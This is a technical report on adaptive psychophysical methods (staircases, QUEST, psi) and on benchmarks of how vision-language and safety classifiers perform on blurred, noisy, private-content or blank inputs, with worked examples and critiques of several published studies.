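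The one-up two-down rule takes a step down only after two correct answers in a row, and a step up after any error. Steps in the two directions are equally likely when

p² = 0.5, so p = 0.707

and a rule that waits for three correct answers in a row balances when

p³ = 0.5, so p = 0.794.

Thresholds from the two rules are not interchangeable. In unbiased 2AFC, 70.7% correct corresponds to a d' of 0.77 and 79.4% to a d' of 1.16. If d' is proportional to contrast, the same observer's contrast threshold is about 50% higher under the three-down rule.

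Neither rule aims at 75%, the halfway point in 2AFC. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, solved this by making the two steps different sizes. The level moves down by S_down after each correct answer and up by S_up after each error, and it stops drifting when the average movement is zero:

p × S_down = (1 − p) × S_up

S_up / S_down = p / (1 − p)

The original paper prints this equation with the two step sizes swapped, as Kaernbach (2009) acknowledged on a mailing list for hearing researchers. For a target of 75% correct, the ratio is 3, so an error moves the level three times as far as a correct answer does. *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations* (Osses and Varnet, 2024) used a ratio of 2.41 to hold people at 70.7% correct while they told "aba" from "ada" in noise.

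The same reasoning can reveal mistakes about where a rule converges. Kaernbach discusses a staircase by Tyler and Gorea that stepped up after every error but stepped down after only a third of the correct answers, chosen at random. They expected it to settle at 79% correct, but it settles at 75%, where the probability of a step down, p/3, equals the probability of a step up, 1 − p. Because its steps are all the same size, this staircase could suit a benchmark with five numbered severities, where a jump of three levels would cross most of the scale.

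Kaernbach simulated 10,000 runs per condition and found that the weighted rule needed about 10% fewer trials than the one-up two-down rule to reach the same precision. Some of that gain may come from the difference in targets rather than the weighting, since the target was 75% correct for the weighted runs and 70.7% for the others. He also assumed that the simulated observer never lapsed, an assumption that matters a good deal for classifiers.

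### A short run, trial by trial

In the following invented 2AFC run, a model sees a new pair of posts on each trial, with both pictures blurred by σ pixels, and picks the unsafe post. The blur starts at σ = 3 and changes in one-pixel steps according to the one-up two-down rule.

| Trials | Blur (σ) | Answers | Next step | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | right, right | more blur | |
| 3–4 | 4 | right, right | more blur | |
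| 5–6 | 5 | right, right | more blur | |
| 7 | 6 | wrong | less blur | 6 |
| 8–9 | 5 | right, wrong | less blur | |
| 10–11 | 4 | right, right | more blur | 4 |
| 12–13 | 5 | right, right | more blur | |
| 14–15 | 6 | right, wrong | less blur | 6 |
| 16–17 | 5 | right, right | more blur | 5 |
| 18 | 6 | wrong | less blur | 6 |
| 19 | 5 | wrong | less blur | |
| 20–21 | 4 | right, right | more blur | 4 |

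A reversal is a level at which the staircase changes direction. Averaging all six gives a threshold of

(6 + 4 + 6 + 5 + 6 + 4) / 6 = 5.2

so the model gets about 70.7% of pairs right at a blur of 5.2 pixels. Thirteen of the 21 trials were at σ = 5 or 6, close to that value.

Other methods give slightly different estimates from the same trials. Discarding the first two reversals, which depend on the starting level, gives 5.25. In his 2009 message, Kaernbach recommends averaging every level after the fourth reversal, including the level for the next trial, had there been one. This gives (6 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 5)/5 = 4.8. He recalls only slight differences between such methods in published comparisons, but those comparisons presumably used longer runs than this one. Levitt recommends at least six or eight reversals, and Kaernbach uses up to 16.

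According to Levitt, when a staircase's steps shrink during a run, a first step twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by about 25%, and one half the ideal size reduces it by nearly 100%, because reaching the threshold then takes so many trials. Testers therefore often start with large steps. For example, Klein-Hennig, Dietz and Hohmann started with 5-decibel steps in a hearing experiment (*Combination of binaural and harmonic masking release effects*, 2015). They cut the steps to 2 decibels after the second reversal and to 1 decibel after the fourth, then averaged the last eight reversals.

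A staircase can also be used only to choose the stimuli, with the threshold taken from a curve fitted to all the answers. In *Galvanic vestibular stimulation produces cross-modal improvements in visual thresholds*, Voros, Sherman and colleagues (2021) used a three-down one-up procedure but reported the 75% point of a fitted curve, which ran from 0.5 to 1 with no lapse rate. If an observer lapses, errors on easy trials shift or flatten such a curve, which can distort the threshold.

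### QUEST, psi and QUEST+

Staircases use only the last few answers to choose the next stimulus. Bayesian procedures use all of them. They start with a prior, a probability for each possible value of the unknown parameters, and then repeat three steps: choose a stimulus, record the response, and update the probabilities. The update multiplies the probability of each candidate by how well that candidate predicted the response:

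new probability ∝ old probability × ψ(x) after a correct answer

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 − ψ(x)] after an error

Suppose the blur threshold can only be σ = 3, 5 or 7, each with a prior probability of one third. The tester shows a pair at σ = 5, where the probability of a correct answer is 0.55 if the threshold is 3, 0.75 if it is 5, and 0.95 if it is 7.

| Candidate threshold | Prior | After a correct answer | After an error |
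|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| σ = 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| σ = 7 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

An error changes the probabilities more than a correct answer does, because a correct answer was more likely than an error under all three candidates. The column that matches the actual response becomes the prior for the next trial.

The procedures differ in what they treat as unknown and how they choose the stimulus. QUEST (Watson and Pelli, 1983) estimates only the curve's position. *jsQUEST*, a version for online experiments, assumes a Weibull curve, a common S-shaped alternative to the cumulative normal. King-Smith and colleagues (1994) class QUEST among the maximum-likelihood methods, which place each stimulus at the threshold that is currently most likely. In the example, the next pair would have a blur of 7 after a correct answer and 3 after an error.

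Kontsevich and Tyler's psi method (1999) estimates the slope as well, and picks the stimulus that is expected to leave the least uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is largest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when only one remains. For each available stimulus, the procedure calculates the candidates' probabilities after a correct answer and after an error, finds the entropy of each set, and averages the two, weighted by the probability of each response. The prior in the example has an entropy of 1.58 bits. A trial at σ = 5 would leave 1.55 bits after a correct answer (probability 0.75) or 1.23 bits after an error (probability 0.25), an average of 1.47. The probability that the model gets a completely clear pair right is the same under all three candidates, so showing that pair would leave the entropy at 1.58 bits whatever the response, and the procedure would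 not choose it.

*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extended this approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, parameters and possible responses. A tester could in principle vary the blur of the picture and the garbling of the caption together, or count a refusal as a third response instead of an error. QUEST+ can also estimate the lapse rate.

But it may estimate that rate poorly. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three procedures on simulated observers for 30 trials each: QUEST+, a variant of psi that can concentrate on chosen parameters, and their own neural network, which learns both to select stimuli and to estimate parameters. All three were about equally accurate when the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope. When the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, QUEST+ did clearly worse than the other two. It chose stimuli to inform all four parameters at once,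 and its choices were dominated by the threshold and slope, which are easier to learn about. When told to target the guess and lapse rates, the network chose extreme stimuli, where errors are unlikely to come from difficulty in seeing the signal.

The comparison reflects the goal more than QUEST+ itself, because the network also did worse on those two rates when Huang and colleagues used it to estimate all four parameters. Their formula also defines the rates differently from the function above. Its lapse rate is the chance that the observer ignores the stimulus, and its guess rate is the chance of a positive response on such a trial. A lapse rate of 0.2 with a guess rate of 0.5 therefore corresponds to γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 in the function above.

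Thirty trials are also very few for this purpose. Even with 30 perfectly clear stimuli, an observer with a 5% lapse rate has a 21% chance of making no errors. With a classifier, the tester can first run 200 undamaged items, which would measure a 5% lapse rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Do classifiers meet the assumptions?

Levitt lists four common assumptions: the curve only rises or only falls, it stays the same throughout the test, it has a specific mathematical shape, and each response is independent of earlier trials. Up-down staircases strictly need only the first. The Bayesian procedures also rely on the assumed shape.

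Adaptive procedures depend on accuracy never rising as damage increases, but a classifier's accuracy sometimes does. Suppose a model's accuracy falls through 75% at σ = 3, recovers to 80% at σ = 5, and falls through 75% again at σ = 7. A weighted staircase that starts with clear pictures will probably settle near 3, while one that starts at σ = 5 will probably settle near 7. Each result looks like an ordinary threshold. Running two staircases from different starting levels can reveal the problem and takes little extra compute, though it can miss a narrow dip.

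It is easier to keep trials independent with a model than with a person. Levitt describes a listener whose chance of reporting a tone depended on the previous answer, enough to shift the 50% threshold by about 1 decibel. A model that receives each item in a new conversation has no previous answer to influence it. If the tester puts many trials into one conversation, Levitt's check for dependence can be used, which switches between two staircases so that trials in one always follow a "yes" and trials in the other always follow a "no". If the two thresholds differ by more than sampling error, the model's answers depend on its previous ones.

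Models also have the advantage of being more stable than people, provided that nobody updates them during the test. Kaernbach stops shrinking the steps after the fourth reversal because people's performance fluctuates, unlike that of the simulated observers in theoretical work. A model with fixed weights is closer to those simulated observers, so the steps can keep shrinking.

The theory behind these procedures also treats responses as random, so the same observer may answer the same stimulus correctly on one trial and wrongly on the next. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If it labels a picture correctly up to some amount of blur and wrongly beyond that, its curve for that picture is a step, and a staircase will move back and forth between the levels on either side of the step. A bisection search is quicker and can find the step among 64 possible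 positions in six queries.

A smooth curve appears only when the tester samples many pictures. If a classifier labels five unsafe pictures correctly up to σ = 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 respectively, it is right about three of them, or 60%, at σ = 4.5. The curve's slope describes how much these limits vary between pictures, and λ is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong even when they are clear. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the collection of pictures. Each trial needs a new picture drawn at random from that collection, because a staircase that reuses a few pictures measures the threshold for only those few.

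Variation between stimuli also affects people. Osses and Varnet gave each of 12 listeners 12,000 trials, using a different noise sample on every trial within a condition. Those differences in the noise alone explained about 8% of the responses in white noise and about 13% in noise whose loudness fluctuated more. So part of what looks like randomness in a human observer comes from the stimulus.

A tester can add randomness to a machine, but must then decide how much. Klein-Hennig and colleagues tested a computer model of hearing with the same staircase as their six listeners, adding random noise to the quantity on which the model based its choice. They set the noise level so that the model matched the human thresholds in one type of condition, so only its results in the other conditions tested the model. Adding noise to a classifier's scores would raise the same problem. Sampling its answers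 at a higher temperature isn't a neutral alternative, because temperature affected more than response bias in Cacioli's experiment.

### When the model fails on clear pictures

A staircase cannot work if its target is above the best score the model can reach. Suppose a model picks the wrong post in 30% of undamaged pairs in 2AFC. Its accuracy never exceeds 70%, so the chance of two correct answers in a row is at most 0.7² = 0.49. Under the one-up two-down rule, steps towards clearer pictures are therefore more common than steps towards blurrier ones at every level, so the staircase drifts to zero blur and keeps returning there.

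The software will still report a threshold. Two correct answers occasionally add a step of blur and a later error removes it, so the run collects reversals as usual. If accuracy stays close to 70% over a range of mild blur, steps up and down are almost equally likely in that range, and the blur level wanders. The average then depends mainly on the starting level and the length of the run.

As the lapse rate rises, it distorts the threshold before it makes the target unreachable. The models in the next table differ only in their lapse rate. Blur affects them all identically, with F following a normal curve that falls to one half at σ = 5 and has a standard deviation of 2 pixels.

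| Lapse rate | Highest possible accuracy | F needed for 70.7% | 70.7% threshold (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.41 | 5.4 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.52 | 4.9 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 1.04 (impossible) | none |

The models differ in how many clear pairs they misjudge, but a tester who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that they differ in how much blur they tolerate.

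The same ceiling occurs in human experiments. In a speech intelligibility test that Levitt describes, the curve flattened sharply at 80%. The experimenters therefore changed the level according to the majority of three answers, which raises 80% to about 90% and makes more of the curve usable. That rule still targets the 50% point, so it doesn't help in 2AFC.

A better remedy for a classifier is to measure the lapse rate λ on undamaged items and set the target accuracy halfway between chance and the ceiling. With a lapse rate of 0.30, the target is 60%, and the weighted rule reaches it with a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Every model in the table would then have a threshold of σ = 5. But at that lapse rate the curve rises by only 20 percentage points instead of 50, so each answer carries less information, and the tester needs about eight times as many trials for the same precision. The report should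 also give the lapse rate next to the threshold, because a classifier that misjudges 30% of clear pairs is poor however well it handles blur.

Removing every pair that a model gets wrong even when the pair is undamaged also raises the ceiling. But each model would be tested on a different, easier set of pairs, so the models' thresholds would no longer be comparable.

### Staircase or full grid?

The usual alternative is a grid, in which the tester fixes the severities in advance and collects answers at each one. Levitt considers this inefficient when the tester wants only one point on the curve, because many trials fall far from it. After simulations and pilot tests, Voros and colleagues chose 50 trials for each visual threshold and 100 for each auditory one. A grid of nine severities with 100 items at each takes 900 trials.

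Those small numbers can be misleading because they suit steep curves. Classifiers A and B from the first section had 75% thresholds of σ = 5 and σ = 7. Near those points, A loses 5 percentage points of accuracy per pixel of blur and B loses 3. Even if all 100 trials fell at the threshold, the standard error of each accuracy would be 4.3 points, or 0.9 pixels for A and 1.4 for B. The 2-pixel difference between the classifiers would have a standard error of 1.7 pixels, so 100 trials each would not establish that their thresholds differ. Reducing that error to 1 pixel would take about 280 trials each.

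Saving queries also matters less with a classifier than with a person, whose time is scarce. A classifier may answer thousands of items cheaply, and a tester can submit a whole grid of them at once, whereas each item in a staircase depends on the previous answers. Adaptive testing makes most sense for models that are slow or expensive to run, perhaps on long videos, or for experiments that need thresholds in many conditions.

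A grid is also much better at revealing unexpected behaviour. According to Levitt, one advantage of fixed levels is that the data cover a wide range and let the tester check the assumed shape of the curve. A grid can show a dip and recovery, a high lapse rate, or a rising false-alarm rate, whereas a staircase may run few trials at the severities where these occur. But the levels must surround the threshold, as course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, and be close enough together to locate it.

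Grids are also easier to reproduce than staircases. Every model and every person can judge the same items at the same severities, and another laboratory can recompute the threshold at 75%, 80% or any other level from the saved answers. In a staircase, two models soon receive different stimuli, so repeating the test requires knowing the rule for changing severity, the step sizes, the starting level, the stopping rule and the order of items. If a deterministic model has judged every item at every severity in a grid, a researcher can replay any staircase over those severities from the stored answers without querying the model again.

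A grid is therefore the safer default for most classifiers. It starts with undamaged items, to measure the lapse rate, and ends with inputs that contain no usable evidence. If the grid shows a single smooth crossing, the tester can add trials where they are most useful. For a normal curve, Levitt calculated that this is at the midpoint for estimating location alone, and about one standard deviation to either side for estimating both location and slope.

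### Adaptive choice of benchmark questions

Researchers already use adaptive testing on language models for a different purpose, which is to estimate a model's overall ability from fewer benchmark questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give the probability of a correct answer as

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the guess rate. This is the psychometric function with a lapse rate of zero, with ability minus difficulty in place of signal strength. After each answer the procedure updates its estimate of θ and picks at random from the five questions that would tell it most about a model of that ability. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, 41 questions out of 5,600 gave estimates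 that differed from those based on the whole set by 0.157 on average, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3.

A blur staircase searches for the severity at which a given model reaches a chosen accuracy. These tests estimate the model's ability instead, and use question difficulty only to do that. Difficulty is also harder to control than blur. A tester can set blur to any value, but Li, Tang and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 3,000 models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues reduced this work by training one model to predict a question's difficulty from its text and another to write questions of a requested difficulty. Both projects tested text models, and their ability scores do not indicate how much damage to an input a model can tolerate.

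## Benchmarks with damaged or missing inputs

Most published benchmarks of damaged images apply each type of damage at fixed levels of severity. This design goes back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test networks that name the main object in a photograph. They applied a fixed list of corruptions to the same test photographs at five levels of severity. The list covered families such as noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts.

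The usual summary of such a grid is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, the tester adds up a model's error rates E over all severities s and divides by the same sum for a reference model:

CE_c = Σ_s E_model(c, s) / Σ_s E_reference(c, s)

The mCE is the average of these ratios over all corruptions. If a model's error rates under fog add up to 200 points and the reference model's add up to 250, the model's ratio for fog is 80%. Dividing by a reference stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The original reference was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

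### Measuring damage against the value of the picture

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended this design to general models that answer questions about images. It tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main comparison covers the nine models that answered directly, and the other two reason at length first. The benchmark alters images in 49 ways. Forty-two of these come in low, middle and high severity, and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down or inverting its colours, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options each.

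A model can answer some questions about a picture without seeing it, because the wording and the options give the answer away. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model with the image removed, and defined

Visual Gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy with the damaged image) / Visual Gain × 100%

A relative corruption error of 100% means the damage has removed the whole benefit of having an image. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with clean images and 40.2% with none, a Visual Gain of 48.2 points. The worst setting lowered its score by 26.3 points, or 55% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, its Visual Gain was only 7.1 points and the worst setting lowered its score by 7.4, so it did slightly worse with damaged images than with none.

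The same idea would work for a screening classifier. Both photographs in the rooftop and trampoline pair have the same caption, so a classifier without the picture would score 50%. Visual Gain is the amount by which the classifier's score with the picture exceeds that 50%.

The next table gives MMBench results for five of the nine models. The third column shows each model's error rate on clean images as a percentage of the rate for Gemma-3-12B, the reference model. It was calculated for this report from the clean accuracies.

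| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Clean error relative to Gemma, % | mCE, % | Visual Gain, points | Mean relative corruption error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 63 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 3.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 79 | 78.2 | 48.4 | 4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 74 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 91 | 92.0 | 44.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 6.4 |

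The mCE values are nearly the same as those in the column before them, so on this benchmark the mCE mostly measures how good a model is on clean pictures and adds little about how well it handles damaged ones. Saxena and colleagues call Qwen3-VL-30B the most robust model on MMBench because of its mCE of 62.9%, but it would have scored about the same if damage had raised its errors and Gemma's in equal proportion. The relative corruption error is more informative here. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma are level on that measure, although their mCEs are 19 points apart.

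Both summaries average over 133 settings, most of which did little harm. The mean loss, found by multiplying the last two columns, is 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B and 2.8 for Gemma. The worst single setting lowered the nine models' scores by between 26 and 34 points. The largest losses came from strong resampling and elastic distortion, which bends the picture locally. Strong resampling removed 66% of the Visual Gain on average. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disrupt the small square patches into which these models divide a picture, but they did not test this.

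Model families also had different weak points, and model size did not explain the differences. Under a strong form of sensor noise, Gemma lost 12.9 points and the Qwen models lost 5.1. Under heavy pixelation, the InternVL models lost 13.0 points and the Qwen models lost 6.1. For an operator whose images mostly have one kind of damage, the results for that kind are more relevant than any average.

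Some of the changes may also alter the right answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9. Mirroring swaps left and right and reverses any writing, so a model can lose a point for correctly describing the mirrored scene, which is not a failure of robustness.

### When damage appears to help

Qwen3-VL-4B had a mean relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, so on average it was more accurate with damaged pictures than with clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model barely relies on vision for these questions.

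With a Visual Gain of 7.1, a relative error of −6.8% is an improvement of only 0.5 points, or two to three questions out of 532. The clean score of 31.5% has a standard error of about 2 points. All 133 settings are compared with that one score, so if the model missed three questions on clean images by chance, every comparison shifts in the model's favour. The small Visual Gain suggests that the model makes little use of these pictures, but there is much weaker evidence that damaging them improved its answers.

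Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds of the corruptions, and argue that such oddities therefore reflect true model behaviour rather than sampling variance. Fixed seeds make the run repeatable, but a different set of 532 questions could still give a different result.

Dividing by a small Visual Gain can also make ordinary losses look large. Gemma lost a similar number of points on MMMU-Pro (2.6) and MMBench (2.8), but its mean relative corruption error was almost four times as high on MMMU-Pro (24.2%) as on MMBench (6.4%). Reports of relative corruption error should therefore include the Visual Gain, so that readers can convert the error back to points.

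One of the on-or-off changes, automatic contrast adjustment, also raised the nine models' average accuracy by 0.2 points on MMMU-Pro and left it unchanged on MMBench, as one would expect from a harmless change.

### Choosing the questions that respond to damage

If a model answers a question from its wording alone, blurring the picture will not change the answer, and a benchmark full of such questions will make every model look robust. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* addresses this with Bench-C, a benchmark that keeps only questions whose answers change when the picture is damaged.

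The selection started from 4,000 multiple-choice questions taken from six existing benchmarks. Three small models answered each question under 19 kinds of damage at five severities. For each model and each kind of damage, the five answers receive a score for how much they vary:

G = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ_k π_k²)

where K is the number of options and π_k is the share of the five answers that went to option k. If a model answers A, A, A, B, B to a question with four options, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and G is 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64. If it answers A five times, G is 0.

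A question stayed in the pool only if each of the three models changed its answer between severities under at least one kind of damage. This left 1,750 questions. Each question's final score was its average G plus a measure of how much it differed from the questions already selected. The final set contained the 849 questions that scored above the mean.

The formula compares the five damaged versions with one another but not with the clean picture. If a model answers correctly on the clean picture but gives the same wrong answer at all five severities, G is 0 for that kind of damage, even though the mildest damage was enough to cause the error. The selection therefore favours questions on which models change their answers between severities over questions they get wrong from the mildest severity onward.

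The benchmark's averages reflect this selection. Across 13 general models and all types of damage, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, a net accuracy loss of 7.2 points. If damage had caused no net loss on the 3,151 discarded questions, the loss over the full pool would have been 1.5 points. The true figure probably lies between the two, since damage also affected answers to some discarded questions. The paper warns that Bench-C does not estimate how often failures occur naturally. The selection also raised the share of charts, maps and web pages and lowered the share of driving scenes.

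The ranking of models depends on whether one measures accuracy or the drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost the most, 11.5 points. Falcon2-VLM lost the least, 4.0 points, but started at 44.1%. A model that gets more answers right can lose more of them, and Qwen2.5-VL was still about 15 points ahead of Falcon2-VLM after its loss.

All 13 models give a probability for every option, so the paper could also check whether confidence falls before the answer changes. Among answers that stayed right, the probability of the chosen option fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. The paper calls such cases silent degradation. That seems a strong term for such a small average fall, although the average can hide larger falls on individual questions. Those larger falls are worth recording for a classifier with a decision threshold, since they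 show which inputs are close to changing label.

### What "severity 3" means

The level numbers in these benchmarks suggest a common scale, but each level is only a setting in a piece of software. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much damage the settings actually do. They applied 59 kinds of degradation at five levels to 5,000 photographs and compared each result with the undamaged original, using three measures:

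- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends on the average squared difference between pixels. It is expressed in decibels, and a lower value means more damage.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small regions. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so a higher value means more damage.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the responses of an image-recognition network to the two pictures. A higher value again means more damage.

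These are their values for six corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, all at severity 3:

| Corruption at severity 3 | PSNR, dB | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Frost | 9.7 | 0.297 | 0.394 |

These PSNR values correspond to a typical pixel error of about 12 brightness levels out of 255 for JPEG compression, 41 for Gaussian noise and 83 for frost. Frost does the most damage by PSNR and SSIM, but Gaussian noise does the most by LPIPS.

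The severity levels of a single corruption can even be out of order. Elastic distortion has a PSNR of 12.8 dB and an LPIPS of 0.511 at level 2, but 18.2 dB and 0.404 at level 5, so level 2 does more damage. SSIM gives the same ordering. A staircase that moved up and down these levels would violate the assumption that accuracy falls as severity rises, because the stimuli are misordered.

This may help explain a puzzling result in VLM-RobustBench. Low-severity glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points, more than middle or high severity did. In Becker and colleagues' measurements of the ImageNet-C version, level 2 of glass blur does slightly less damage than level 1 by PSNR and SSIM, though slightly more by LPIPS. VLM-RobustBench sets its own severity levels, so these measurements do not apply to it directly. Measuring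 its three levels in the same way would show whether the result comes from the models or from how the levels were set.

The same name can also refer to different damage in two programs. Becker and colleagues show that "Gaussian blur" from a robustness benchmark does not match "Gaussian blur" from an image-quality research set at the same level. ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally hurt an object detector more than image-quality distortions with the same level number, as expected of a set designed as a stress test.

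A physical quantity is safer than a level, but it also needs a full description. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred pictures with a σ of 2 pixels inside a window of 5 by 5 pixels. The window cuts off the outer part of the blur, so the actual spread is about 1.3 pixels. Erol tested two compact general models on blurred versions of 100 pictures that both had answered correctly when clean, and each model got three wrong. Accuracy could only fall in that design, and three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate from below 1% to about 8%, so the result is weak evidence of which model tolerates blur better.

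Becker and colleagues advise against replacing level numbers with one of the three measures and treating it as the true severity, because the measures describe the damage and do not predict how hard a task becomes. For example, a photograph brightened throughout at level 3 has a PSNR of 12.9 dB, worse than with Gaussian noise at the same level, because every pixel has changed. But the scene usually remains easy to recognise. Likewise, strong darkening lowered the MMBench scores of the models in VLM-RobustBench by only 1.6 points.

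The cause of the damage matters as well as its amount, because a detector that works on defocused images may fail on motion-blurred ones, even if the two look alike and have similar scores. Defocus depends on the lens and on how far away each object is, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure. Becker and colleagues therefore label each degradation by where it arises (the scene, the camera, the processing software or the transmission) and by how it looks. A threshold study can use the same labels, report the exact setting and the measured damage for each stimulus, and fit a separate curve to each corruption. All three measures need the undamaged original, so they cannot be used to grade a photograph that was already blurred when it arrived.

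### Privacy classification under noise

*VLM-RobustBench* and Bench-C score an answer only as right or wrong, but for a screening classifier it also matters whether an error is a false alarm or a miss. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) recorded both kinds of error on 1,796 photographs, a quarter of which people had labelled private. They asked two general models, LLaVA and Phi-3-V, whether each image was likely to contain private information, and compared the results with those of S2P, a small dedicated classifier that two of them had built.

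The models already performed very differently on clean images. LLaVA correctly identified 89% of the private images but also labeled 43% of the public ones private. For S2P the figures were 63% and 12%, and for Phi-3-V they were 43% and 9%. S2P's overall accuracy was 16 points higher than LLaVA's, but the two models were about equally good at distinguishing private images from public ones (d' was 1.5 for S2P and 1.4 for LLaVA). Most of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from LLaVA's lower threshold for labeling an image private.

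Baia and colleagues then compressed the pictures, changed their brightness and added two kinds of noise. Salt noise turns scattered pixels white, and Gaussian noise changes every pixel's value by a random amount.

| Damage | LLaVA (general) | Phi-3-V (general) | S2P (dedicated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, down to quality 25 | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Brightness | Little change | More answers without a clear yes or no | Less accurate on much darker pictures |
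| Salt noise | More public pictures called private | More answers without a clear yes or no | Less accurate under heavy noise |
| Gaussian noise | Little change | Most answers without a clear yes or no | Less accurate under heavy noise |

When LLaVA changed a correct answer, it nearly always went from public to private. Pictures that it had correctly called private mostly stayed private under all four kinds of damage. Baia and colleagues regard this as good behaviour for protecting privacy, and it is for an operator whose main concern is leaks. But it is weaker evidence of robust vision, because LLaVA already called more than half of all the pictures private, and a program that labelled every picture private would pass the same test perfectly.

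Phi-3-V often replied that it could not tell. It gave no clear decision for 7.07% of clean images (127) and 33.46% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise (601). Baia and colleagues counted all such answers as "private", so noise that left the model unable to decide could raise its recorded hit rate. They acknowledge that this rule makes Phi-3-V look more robust than it is.

Even without noise, the rule for counting undecided answers matters a great deal. Phi-3-V catches 43% of the private pictures if undecided answers count as private and 26% if they count as public. For a third general model, MiniCPM, 88% of answers to this question were undecided. Its hit rate was 82% if those answers count as private and 5% if they count as public, so it reflects the rule almost entirely.

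The results under the two rules imply that, on clean images, Phi-3-V was undecided on 17% of the private pictures and only 4% of the public ones, so an undecided answer was some evidence that a picture was private. If that pattern held under noise, sending undecided cases to a human reviewer would be reasonable. If the extra 474 undecided answers were instead spread evenly over private and public pictures, reviewers would mostly receive harmless photographs. Reporting the undecided share separately for each class at every severity would show which is the case.

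### Safety classifiers with nothing to judge

The simplest check on a safety classifier is to remove the content it is meant to judge. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models (seven general models and eight dedicated safety classifiers). It took queries from seven existing datasets and replaced the text with a repeated mask word, the image with a blank white one, the audio with silence and the video with a blank clip, each the same length or size as the original. Nothing harmful remained, so every "unsafe" answer was a false alarm.

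Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model, raised false alarms on an average of 87% of these empty queries across the four kinds of input. MultiGuard, a dedicated classifier, averaged 77%. Two larger general models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and MiMo-V2.5, raised almost none, as did the OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni classifiers.

Wang and colleagues call such false alarms "safety hallucination", meaning a verdict without evidence. Their results on ordinary inputs suggest at least two causes. The table shows results for eight of the 15 models, in per cent.

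| Model | Blank image flagged | Silent audio flagged | Ordinary image question flagged | Harmless picture with suspicious wording flagged | Combined harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 99 | 100 | 93 | 79 | 69 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (general) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (general) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 71 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 58 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 after safety training | 20 | 96 | 0 | 19 | 17 |
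| MultiGuard (dedicated) | 79 | 84 | 0 | 84 | 51 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B (dedicated) | 0 | 2 | 21 | 74 | 73 |
| OmniGuard-7B (dedicated) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 93% of ordinary, harmless questions about images as unsafe. Because it flags nearly everything, its false alarms on blank images need no separate explanation. MultiGuard flagged none of the ordinary questions but 79% of the blank images, so the missing content itself seems to trigger its false alarms, possibly because blank inputs are unlike anything in its training data. The experiment does not test that explanation.

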